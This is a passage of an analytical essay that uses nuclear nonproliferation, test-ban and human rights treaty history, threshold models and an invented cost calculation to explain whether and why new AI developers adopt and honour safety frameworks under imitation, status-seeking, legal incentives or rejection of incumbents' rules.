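Material explanations are harder to rule out. Japan had frozen most of its grant aid to China over the tests in 1995, though it left its much larger loans alone. The Japan Times' *Chinese nuclear threat is real* (1999), an opinion piece, repeats a press report that the American defence secretary had offered China technology for simulating tests by computer if it signed. It also guesses that China was close to a technical breakthrough and could do without further tests. The article offers no proof of either, but the guess, if right, would weaken Johnston's case. If the last tests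 had given the army most of what it needed, China gave up little by signing. The nuclear powers accepted that the ban would constrain the modernisation of their weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But Arnett, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI soon after the signing, judged that improving missiles and aircraft already mattered more than improving warheads. The treaty left China free to improve its missiles and aircraft.

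The French political scientist David Ambrosetti, reviewing Johnston's book, doubts that anyone can separate status from material power. A good reputation helps individual officials obtain money and posts from their own government, and powerful states help decide which conduct other states will condemn. Both points apply to AI companies, where a reputation for responsibility may attract recruits and customers. A pure desire for esteem is probably rare, so the useful question is whether a company complies when esteem is the main thing it would gain.

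Johnston himself gives counter-examples. In 1996 China accepted stricter rules on landmines under an existing UN convention, but it then refused to sign the 1997 Ottawa treaty, which banned anti-personnel mines altogether. It also disregarded criticism of its human rights record. The Ottawa talks had taken place outside the usual diplomatic forums, with campaign groups in a leading role, and the United States and Russia stayed out too. China was therefore not the only major power to refuse, and it did not much value its critics' opinion. Mukherjee adds that rising powers tend to support an institution when its membership is open and its procedures treat them as equals. A Chinese or Emirati developer may care a good deal about its standing and still be indifferent to the approval of a club of developers in San Francisco.

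China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty also shows that a newcomer seeking status may have to do little beyond signing. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China had still not ratified it 25 years after signing. In 2020 American officials said they suspected China of secretly carrying out very small nuclear tests, which China denied.

### When the bomb itself brought prestige

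The desire for status can also give newcomers a reason to act against a norm. When France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in 1960, President de Gaulle declared in a telegram that the country was stronger and prouder from that morning. Great powers then had the bomb, so a country that wanted to be seen as a great power had a reason to build one.

In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), the political scientist Scott Sagan contrasts France with Ukraine, which inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991 and gave them up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had changed what the weapons signified, and Ukrainians who wanted to join Europe could see that keeping them would group their country with states such as North Korea rather than with France. Status explains only part of Ukraine's choice, because it also received security assurances and compensation and would have struggled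 to maintain the weapons.

The older meaning persisted, however. Arnett described the norm against testing as universally accepted, but in May 1998 India and then Pakistan carried out a series of nuclear tests. India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told parliament that nuclear status was "India's due, the right of one-sixth of humankind". India had refused to join a treaty that reserved this status for five countries, and it sought the status by breaking the norm against testing.

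AI developers compete for prestige in a similarly divided field. Safety researchers and some governments respect a developer for publishing a careful system card, while engineers, investors and the national press respect one for topping a benchmark or giving away a powerful model. A newcomer that cares only about standing will do whatever its preferred audience admires more, and the larger audience probably admires capability at present.

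### Do governments keep the promises they make for show?

Human rights treaties provide the largest body of evidence on adoption without conviction. Most are weakly enforced, and nearly every government wants to be seen supporting them. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over about forty years in five areas: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Without statistical controls, countries that had ratified the treaties generally did better. Once she controlled for factors such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was no longer associated with better conduct, and in several cases it was associated with worse. It was often associated with improvement only among full democracies.

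Hathaway's explanation is that ratifying a treaty expresses a position, and other states reward that position because they can hardly observe how a government actually behaves. Once rewarded, the government may face less pressure to improve. Goodman and Jinks objected in 2003 that she assumed a treaty should start to work at ratification, although governments may reform beforehand to qualify, or take years afterwards to build the necessary institutions.

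Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which studied state repression, including killings, torture and political imprisonment, in a worldwide sample of governments from 1976 to 1999. Ratifying more treaties did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with more of it, which they called the "paradox of empty promises". But governments repressed less in countries whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations. They interpret this to mean that the treaties made human rights legitimate everywhere, and that activists could use this legitimacy even against governments that had signed for show.

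Christopher Fariss then challenged the scores used in both studies, which researchers derive largely from the annual reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), he argues that the people who write these reports have grown stricter. They look harder for abuse, look in more places and count more acts as abuse, so a country whose conduct is steadily improving can receive the same score year after year. Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a government's true respect for rights, which can't be observed directly, from many sources at once. These include records of mass killings and other large events, which historians revise as they learn more. He assumed that the standards behind these records had not shifted in the same way. On the corrected estimates, respect for rights had improved since the early 1980s,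 and the link between ratifying the UN Convention against Torture and actual conduct became positive.

David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on that assumption. They argue that mass killings have become rarer, but that this doesn't necessarily mean police torture fewer prisoners. The dispute remains open, but it has made the claim that ratification makes governments behave worse look much weaker than it did in 2005. There is stronger evidence that a signature alone achieves little.

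People who score AI companies are likely to face the same problem. Reviewers in 2026 check system cards for things that nobody looked for in 2023, such as signs that the model recognised it was being tested. A newcomer could improve every year and still appear just as far below the standard, while nobody re-scores an incumbent's early cards against the newer criteria.

Decoupling can also start before anyone signs an agreement. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional weapons, argues that states create weak, face-saving institutions when they feel social pressure to reach an agreement but disagree about whether one is worth having. If the text they negotiate is loose enough, they never need to break it. A developer can do the same by publishing a framework full of things it "may" do. Outsiders will never catch it in a breach, so a low count of broken promises means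 little unless one also knows how much the company promised.

### How an insincere promise can bind

*The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink, 1999) argues that a government's signature can matter even if it signs for show. The book studies eleven countries, including Chile, Kenya, Indonesia and Poland, and proposes a "spiral model" with five phases. In the first, a government represses its opponents and few people abroad know. In the second, activists publicize the repression, and the government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. In the third, as pressure grows, the government makes concessions it considers minor, such as releasing some prisoners or inviting an inspector. In the fourth, it ratifies treaties, changes its laws and stops disputing the norm, though it may still violate it. In the fifth, it mostly complies.

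The concessions are the turning point. A minister who calls a report of torture false has stopped claiming that outsiders have no right to object to torture. The argument is then about facts, and the minister has accepted the standard by which others will judge them. Risse calls this self-entrapment. Each new denial makes it more embarrassing to return to the old position, and opponents at home can quote the government's own words.

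The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 shows how this can happen. The Soviet Union wanted the West to recognise Europe's post-war borders, and in exchange it accepted human rights clauses it had no intention of honouring. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to monitor whether their government complied, and in January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents founded Charter 77 on a similar basis. The authorities imprisoned many of them. Communist rule lasted more than another decade, and economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms contributed greatly to its end, so Helsinki was at best one cause among several.

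Some countries in the original study never got past concessions. Tunisia's government learned to use the language of human rights abroad while it tightened control at home. In a second volume, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), Risse, Ropp and Sikkink admitted that they had explained commitment better than compliance. They now expected the spiral to stall where a state cannot control its own police, or where the government is not vulnerable to pressure over money or reputation. Goodman and Jinks (2008), in *Incomplete Internalization and Compliance with Human Rights Law*, address the related worry that acculturation might make non-compliance permanent. They too argue that shallow acceptance can be a step toward deeper acceptance.

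An AI company could entrap itself in much the same way. An executive who tells a reporter that a launch complied with the company's framework has accepted the framework as the right test, which the next launch will also have to pass. But the spiral depends on people who can see violations and publicise them, as activists and courts do within states. In a company, the people who see violations are mostly employees, and the company can fire them.

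### Ten developers, and then nine

In Finnemore and Sikkink's cascade, a norm spreads quickly once enough states have adopted it, so the cascade depends on when each state is willing to adopt. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of process mathematically in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), with a crowd on the edge of a riot as his main example. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does.

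Suppose ten developers, A to J, are each deciding whether to publish a safety framework. A has a threshold of 0, meaning it will publish whatever the others do. B will publish once one other developer has, C once two have, and so on up to J, which needs nine. A publishes first, so B publishes too. C then follows because two others have published, D follows because three have, and this continues until all ten have published.

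Now suppose D will never publish. A, B and C publish as before. E needs four others to publish first and sees only three, so it waits, and so does everyone after it. Only three developers publish, although nine of the ten are as willing as before.

Let N(x) be the number of developers with a threshold of x or less. If x developers have published so far, N(x) will have published after the next round, and the process stops when N(x) = x. In the first case, N(x) is x + 1 until all ten have published. Without D, N(3) = 3, so the process stops with three developers having published.

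Whether D refuses or only hesitates matters a great deal. Suppose its threshold is 4 rather than 3. The cascade still stops at three, but if a government persuades D to publish, the count reaches four, E follows, and the other five join in turn. If D will never publish, a government that persuades E gains only E, because F needs five others and sees four. Each later developer would also be one short, even if every developer before it except D had published. A summit with a deadline could therefore achieve a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the exact thresholds, which nobody can observe in advance.

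Granovetter concluded that one cannot infer people's attitudes from the collective outcome, so the number of published frameworks, whether three or ten, doesn't show whether the industry cares about safety. His simplest model gives everyone equal weight, but a real developer probably gives more weight to its closest rivals or to companies it admires, so a refusal by Meta would matter more than one by a small start-up. Developers can also copy only what they can see, so imitation should spread good documents faster than good security.

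### How imitators and status-seekers would behave

A developer that imitates others should adopt a safety framework when it first faces a problem it doesn't understand, even without a deadline. This typically happens as its models approach the capabilities of those made by the developers it copies. A developer seeking status should adopt one when people are paying attention, either just before a summit or a major launch, or soon after public criticism from someone whose opinion it values.

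A developer that imitates others may copy even a commitment it cannot carry out, such as an open-weight developer's promise to cut off access if a model proves dangerous. A developer that seeks standing has more reason to edit what it copies, and will keep the headings that reviewers look for but weaken the obligations under them, much as China joined the test-ban talks and then haggled over inspections.

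Emulators and status-seekers will both often neglect demanding work that outsiders cannot see, so decoupling is a poor way to tell them apart. Their reactions to advice are a better guide. Suppose a researcher privately tells a company that its biological tests are too easy. An emulator should be grateful, because it wanted to test properly but did not know how, whereas a status-seeker has little reason to act until the researcher publishes the criticism.

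Developers that imitate incumbents and developers that seek standing should differ most when incumbents loosen their rules. An imitator loosens its own rules too, but a developer seeking standing responds to its audience rather than to incumbents. If governments and scientists still expect the stricter practice, it may keep that practice and benefit from comparing well with incumbents.

Granovetter's arithmetic suggests how fast imitation could reverse. Suppose all ten developers have published frameworks, and each keeps its own only if enough others have one. If A withdraws, J sees only eight others when it needs nine, so it gives up its framework. Developer I is then one short and withdraws too, followed by H and eventually B. A single withdrawal can therefore lead all ten to drop their frameworks, but only if it comes from the developer that started the cascade and none of the other nine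 has since found its own reason to continue.

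## The view that newcomers respond to law, markets and threats

A developer that would be fined for having no safety framework has a reason to keep one whatever its rivals do. Rationalists think such incentives account for most of what looks like socialization. In their view, a newcomer publishes a framework because it could otherwise be punished by regulators, lose customers or have to pay damages, and it would stop if those threats went away.

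The obvious objection is that the threats often look too weak. When sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, no law required any of them to have a safety framework. Rationalists can answer that a threat may work without anyone carrying it out. Their best evidence comes from research on nuclear weapons.

### Sanctions that work before anyone imposes them

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so in the following decades, according to Brown University's profile of the political scientist Nicholas Miller. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) credits much of the decline to American sanctions, although they rarely stop a programme already under way.

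The argument depends on which states come under sanctions. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and eight rely on American trade and protection. Those eight foresee the sanctions and never start. The other two have little to lose, so they go ahead and continue even after the United States punishes them. Anyone who counted only the sanctions imposed would find two failures and no successes, although the threat had deterred eight governments.

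The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, after Congress wrote them into law. Miller finds that afterwards only insulated, inward-looking regimes pursued nuclear weapons. Miller draws on a statistical analysis of countries worldwide between 1950 and 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Both countries had begun programmes before the threat was credible and gave them up under American pressure, despite having dangerous neighbours.

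Miller's account leaves some room for norms. He measures vulnerability by a state's economic and military dependence on the United States, and notes that dependent states are also more likely to be sensitive to norms the United States sponsors. An ally that forgoes nuclear weapons may therefore fear sanctions, care about American opinion, or both. Jayita Sarkar, reviewing Miller's later book in a roundtable from ISSF, an online forum for security scholars, praised it for including norms and domestic politics in a rationalist argument. Threats of sanctions deter less if the next government may drop them, and another reviewer in the roundtable asked whether such a policy can survive partisan politics, given that President Trump overturned his predecessor's nuclear deal with Iran.

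If Miller's reasoning also holds for AI, a small number of fines would not prove that a law is weak, because the companies with the most to lose would already have complied. Regulators would mainly be taking action against companies with little to lose.

### Who can afford to defy the rules

Etel Solingen's *Nuclear Logics* (2007) looks for the source of vulnerability inside each country, comparing how leaders stayed in power in nine states in East Asia and the Middle East. Leaders who relied on exports and foreign investment, as in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had a lot to lose from a weapons programme that would alarm their trading partners. Leaders who relied on protected industries, the army and nationalist feeling, as in North Korea, Iraq and Libya, had less to lose, and a bomb could even help them at home. Solingen's argument also helps explain Egypt's decision to join the NPT, because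 President Anwar Sadat had been opening the economy to the West since 1974.

India, which is not one of the nine, fits less well. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy, and the United States lifted most of the resulting sanctions in 2001. An open economy gives leaders a reason for restraint, but prestige or fear can outweigh it. By the same logic, an AI company that sells to European banks should be more careful than one that serves a protected home market.

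Punishing the remaining states takes resources that someone has to provide. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two older accounts of the NPT, one as a grand bargain that most states prefer to a world full of nuclear powers, and the other as a cartel through which the great powers keep the weapons to themselves. Coe and Vaynman argue that it has to be both. Some states would build a bomb unless someone stopped them, so the superpowers must coerce them, which is feasible only because most states comply voluntarily. The superpowers also have to cooperate, since otherwise one would do the enforcing while the other took advantage.

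Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble newly nuclear allies had caused both superpowers, and they find support in data on how the two reacted to states that did not join or comply. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), thinks this gives too much weight to France and China. He argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers cooperated because each could now destroy the other. Julia Macdonald, in the same forum, finds the model persuasive but asks whether it still works when one superpower has to enforce the rules alone.

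Hal Brands, a third reviewer in Maddux's forum, points out that states hold back more readily when they expect the great powers to restrain their rivals as well. This assurance matters to AI companies too. A newcomer can get it from a law that covers every developer in a market, but not from a voluntary pledge, which a competitor may refuse to sign.

### Treaties that citizens can use

No superpower enforces human rights treaties, but Beth Simmons's *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) finds that enforcement can come from within the countries that ratify them. A treaty can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court, and encourage people to organise because they now have a recognised claim. Simmons finds the strongest effects in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where people have both a reason to use the treaty and some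 chance of succeeding. Citizens of stable democracies already have most of these rights, and those of harsh autocracies cannot safely demand them.

One of Simmons's cases is Israel, which ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1991. Lawyers and activists used the convention in their campaign against the security service's interrogation methods, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled several of those methods unlawful. The judgment rested mainly on domestic law, so the treaty's contribution is hard to measure.

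Simmons's account overlaps with the spiral model, in which critics can quote a government's insincere promise against it. But in Simmons's account, a court can order even a government that feels no embarrassment to change course. For AI, this means a rule's effect depends on who can enforce it and whether they can detect a breach.

### What the law asks of AI developers

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the main American and European rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes several of the same rules as possible models for Chinese regulators. The table combines both accounts with the dates and maximum penalties in the laws.

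| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | models trained with at least 10^25 operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | developers of models above 10^26 operations with yearly revenue over $500 million | same as California |
| Framework | yes, before the model goes on the market | publish and follow one | publish and follow one |
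| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| In force | duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

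The EU code is voluntary, and most large Western developers have signed it, though Meta has not. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's binding duties and show by other means that they do. Signatories sort risks into tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must describe abilities that no current model has, and signatories estimate when their models will have them. The code also requires outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

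California's penalties are small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue, but a developer that violates its own published framework now breaks the law. This makes developers more likely to keep their existing promises, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to promise less next time. Illinois has since approved a stricter law, SB 315, which also requires developers to hire outside auditors.

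Under the AI Act, the European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For some developers, this would cost far more than a fine of 3% of turnover.

### An accord without penalties

The federal government has relied on looser pressure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should have four layers of control:

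- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Under deadlines issued in December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the 31st. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges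 remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Rationalists can still explain why companies would comply, because the government has other ways to hurt them. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. In October the federal task force that oversees the accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

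The government's review of new models works in a similar way. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order rules out a mandatory licence, but the White House decided not to publish the framework for these reviews, according to Fortune (2026). Because the rules are voluntary and unpublished, a developer cannot calculate the penalty for breaking them, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who run the reviews.

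The accord is hard to interpret as a test because an executive who signs a document beside the president also gains standing. The companies' behaviour after the ceremony will be more informative, especially whether they give their auditors enough access to find embarrassing problems.

### Customers, investors, insurers and courts

Developers can also lose business if their safety or security is weak. A bank or hospital that builds an AI model into its work may ask how the developer tested it, and governments are large customers with strict security requirements. CSIS argues that since most leading developers work with the US government, all of them now need sound security.

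A company that lists its stock must also tell investors beforehand what could go wrong, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of real-world harm from models that act autonomously. A company takes a legal risk if it tells investors it follows a safety framework and then doesn't follow it.

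Fear of liability now rests on an actual case. Duball also reports on a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A legal advocacy group and a law firm brought the case in San Francisco under a California law against computer intrusion. They argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself on the grounds that its system acted autonomously. The case resembles the process Simmons describes, in which private citizens go to court to enforce a rule. If the plaintiffs win, developers will have a financial reason to contain models during testing, regardless of what their frameworks promise.

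Insurers could have a similar influence by charging developers with poor safeguards higher premiums or refusing to cover them. There is little public evidence so far that an insurer or a private customer has caused a newcomer to adopt a framework, so this part of the case is mostly a prediction.

### One launch in numbers

An imaginary newcomer has worldwide sales of $2 billion a year and a new model that falls under both the Californian and European rules. Proper testing would delay the launch by four weeks, at $10 million a week in lost profit, and cost another $10 million in staff and computing. Full compliance would therefore cost $50 million.

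If the company ignores the rules instead, it faces an even chance that California will fine it $1 million for each of five violations, an expected cost of $2.5 million. It also faces an even chance of the maximum European fine of $60 million (3% of $2 billion), an expected cost of $30 million. If fines were the only threat, the company would save money by launching at once.

Now add market access. The company makes $300 million a year in Europe, and there is a one in ten chance that the Commission will order the model off the market for a year. That adds $30 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $62.5 million, and compliance becomes cheaper. In symbols, the company complies if

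C < F + qM,

where C is the full cost of compliance, F the expected fines, q the chance of losing the market and M the profit it would lose. With these numbers, the decision changes once q exceeds about 6%.

The company's third option is to publish a framework and skip most of the tests. Suppose this costs $2 million and cuts the chance of each punishment to a fifth.

| Expected cost, $ million | Full compliance | Framework on paper only | No compliance |
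|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, testing and paperwork | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Californian penalties | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| European fine | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| Loss of the European market | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| **Total** | **50** | **14.5** | **62.5** |

The paper framework is by far the cheapest option, so a calculating company will choose decoupling if it can get away with it. Full compliance is the better choice only if the paper framework leaves more than about three-quarters of the original risk in place. On this view, that is why outside auditors matter so much and why developers might resist them.

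Competition also affects the decision. If a rival is about to launch and each week of delay costs $20 million instead of $10 million, full compliance costs $90 million, and the company would rather risk the penalties. All these figures are invented, and real executives can only guess at the probabilities. When they can't estimate the risk at all, they may resort to emulation, doing what other developers do.

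### Laws that follow practice

Constructivists, who explain behavior mainly through norms, can object that the incentive view overlooks the norms that preceded the law. Twelve companies had frameworks before California passed SB 53, so legislators required what leading developers already did. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Anthropic also published a model transparency framework intended for legislators.

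The changes to the bills support this account. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the later state bills that CSIS compares includes that requirement. New York's RAISE Act lost its mandatory outside evaluations, its protections for whistleblowers and its ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS describes the process as "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape the rules in several places at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. On this account, a newcomer that obeys SB 53 is following a norm from 2023 that the law now enforces with a penalty.

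Rationalists have two good replies. First, companies also faced some threat when they made the early promises. When the White House (2023) announced its second round of voluntary commitments, it said the administration was moving "urgently on regulatory action". Companies may have volunteered in the hope of avoiding or shaping a law. Second, the provisions that disappeared were among the most burdensome for developers, as one would expect if companies were protecting their interests.

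The law also goes beyond existing practice in some places. California counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, whereas OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for thousands of victims. A developer that only wrote down its existing practices would not have chosen California's lower threshold.

The constructivist account better explains where the rules came from, but a newcomer that had no part in making them still needs a reason to obey, and penalties can provide one even if nobody at the company believes in the norm. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from the public is harder to explain by incentives because, as CSIS notes, no authority could have compelled it. Yet Anthropic may have feared lawsuits or a government reaction, and because it is an incumbent, its decision cannot show how newcomers behave.

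### Signs that a company is counting costs

A company that responds to incentives should adopt a framework when a rule begins to apply to it. The relevant dates are 1 January 2026 in California, 2 August 2026 in the EU, 1 January 2027 in New York, and the date a developer's revenue passes $500 million or it starts selling in Europe. If a company adopts a full framework well before any of these dates, and expects no large customer or lawsuit, that is evidence against this explanation.

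If a newcomer is calculating, its framework should follow the statute closely. It will include every required heading but make as few firm commitments as the law allows, because California penalises a company for breaking its own promises. A calculating company would remove an ambitious clause that a company imitating Anthropic might copy without noticing the legal risk.

On this view, a company will do costly safety work if an auditor, employee or court is likely to discover its absence, and will cut corners elsewhere. Model weights are a partial exception because they are the company's main asset, so it has a reason to protect them even if nobody is checking. The poor record on weight security that Bengio and colleagues cite therefore counts slightly against this view, though the company's incentive is weaker than it could be because much of the damage from a stolen model would fall on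 other people.

If incumbents loosen their rules, a calculating newcomer will check what the law still requires and do only that. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law guarantees less than it seems to. The clearest evidence would come from a repeal of the law, or from a model that the company releases only where no such law applies. If the company still runs the same safety tests in either case, fear of penalties cannot be the whole explanation.

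## The view that newcomers reject the norms as self-serving

A newcomer can understand a safety norm, know that others expect it to comply, and still refuse, usually because it believes the incumbents wrote the rules to protect their own lead. The Brazilian diplomat João Augusto de Araújo Castro made this charge against the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1971, arguing that it would freeze world power in the hands of those who already had it. In 2026, China's Commerce Ministry and several American investors made similar charges about the rules that AI incumbents propose.

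The argument has three premises:

1. The rules cost newcomers more than they cost the first arrivals.
2. The first arrivals exempt themselves from the heaviest duty.
3. The danger they cite is a pretext for keeping others back.

Objectors conclude that a newcomer has no duty to obey such rules. This doesn't quite follow even if all three premises are true, because a rule can benefit those who wrote it and still prevent a disaster. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both support bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because they sell more when the shops are shut. The bootleggers' support doesn't prove the Baptists wrong. At most, the premises show that the terms are unfair and that newcomers should be wary of the first arrivals' claims about danger.

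### Two classes of state

The NPT counts as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified with its test of October 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up the option of a bomb and opening all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, which the five recognised powers need not do. India had taken part in the negotiations but decided in 1968 not to sign.

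The best-known statement of India's case is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), written after India's nuclear tests that May. Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to Prime Minister Vajpayee, argued that the nuclear powers and their allies, from Vancouver to Vladivostok, all relied on nuclear deterrence while telling India to do without it. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He held that either everyone should disarm or every country had an equal claim to security.

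Singh thought the unfairness had worsened in the 1990s. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, so the five powers' privilege was at least formally temporary. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely and without conditions. The following year, after the nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests, negotiators finished the test ban. They included a clause that kept it from taking effect until India and 43 other states had joined. Singh called this coercive, and was especially annoyed that China had insisted on it, since China had supplied nuclear technology to Pakistan.

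Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, accepted that the dispute was partly about the rules. In his account of the talks, available from Brookings (2016), he traced the tests to "long-festering differences" over those rules.

The premise about unequal burdens is true of the NPT, which openly divides its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states. Most non-nuclear members get something valuable in return, because their neighbours also promise not to build nuclear weapons. India would have gained much less from joining, because China was a recognised nuclear power and Pakistan was working on a bomb outside the treaty.

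The five powers did not have to give up their weapons, but they had promised to negotiate towards disarmament. By 1998 the world's stock of warheads had roughly halved from its mid-1980s peak, but none of the five had set a date for giving up its last ones. Singh could also cite the International Court of Justice, which held unanimously in 1996 that states must bring disarmament talks to a conclusion.

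The claim that the danger was a pretext is much harder to believe. India had itself called for an end to testing in 1954, a fair nonproliferation treaty in 1965 and a phased abolition of nuclear weapons in 1988. A government that makes such proposals presumably thinks the danger is real. The superpowers did want to preserve their position, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the Nonproliferation Treaty can be both a cartel and a bargain most states prefer.

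Critics within India doubted that unfairness was the real motive. A writer in the magazine Himal Southasian argued that India's relations with China had improved and that the nuclear threat to India had fallen, and mocked the idea of fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a public desire for international recognition. Singh himself wrote that India's motive was security. The treaty's unfairness was probably the best public argument for the tests, but India's leaders also had other reasons to conduct them.

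### Six countries with much the same grievance

Like India, Argentina and Brazil objected strongly to the NPT, which the Argentine diplomat José María Ruda called the disarmament of the disarmed. Yet Argentina and Brazil both eventually joined, as did South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs.

| Country | Joined the NPT | Nuclear record | Main rival at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1991 | built six bombs, then dismantled them | Cuban troops were leaving Angola |
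| Argentina | 1995 | could enrich uranium but built no bomb | reconciled with Brazil |
| Brazil | 1998 | could enrich uranium but built no bomb | reconciled with Argentina |
| India | never | tested in 1974 and 1998 | China and Pakistan |
| Pakistan | never | tested in 1998 | India |
| Israel | never | has never confirmed its arsenal | several neighbouring states |

The treaty was no fairer in 1998 than in 1968, so its unfairness can't explain why some objectors joined and others didn't. Differences in their security explain more. South Africa's white government had feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa, but this threat faded after the 1988 agreement to withdraw Cuban troops from Angola. The government was also preparing to give up power, and may not have wanted to hand nuclear weapons to its successors. The three holdouts still had enemies they considered dangerous. Pakistan said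 for years that it would sign if India did, and Israel rarely argued that the treaty was discriminatory.

Solingen argues that leaders who need foreign trade and investment avoid nuclear weapons. This also fits Argentina and Brazil, whose presidents were opening their economies in the early 1990s. But India was opening its economy too, and it kept its nuclear weapons program. Six cases are too few to separate these causes.

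A government that objects to who wrote a rule may accept much the same rule from a body it helped to create. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other as equals before they joined the NPT. In 1991 they set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear plants. When Brazil's congress approved the treaty in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps towards disarmament.

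China attacked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower monopoly for more than two decades, then joined as one of the five states it allows to have nuclear weapons and pressed India over the test ban. A country can stop objecting to a hierarchy once it has a good place in it, and an AI company may likewise stop complaining about frontier rules when it reaches the frontier.

### Bangkok, 1993

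Human rights provide a milder case of refusal. Asian governments met in Bangkok in the spring of 1993 to prepare for a UN conference on human rights in Vienna. In the United Nations' *Bangkok Declaration* (1993), they reaffirmed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, called human rights universal and stated that no violation could be justified. Many people nonetheless remember the declaration as a rejection of universal rights in favour of "Asian values".

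Most of their complaints were about how other governments used the norm. They objected to double standards, aid conditioned on human rights, and the use of rights for political pressure. They also wanted a more democratic United Nations. Their main reservation about the norm's content was that states should bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion.

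This reservation was convenient for governments such as China's and Myanmar's, which imprisoned peaceful critics. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) records that campaign groups from Asia and the Pacific met in Bangkok just before the governments did and refused to accept culture as an excuse for abuses. So some of the people on whose behalf the governments objected did not share the objection.

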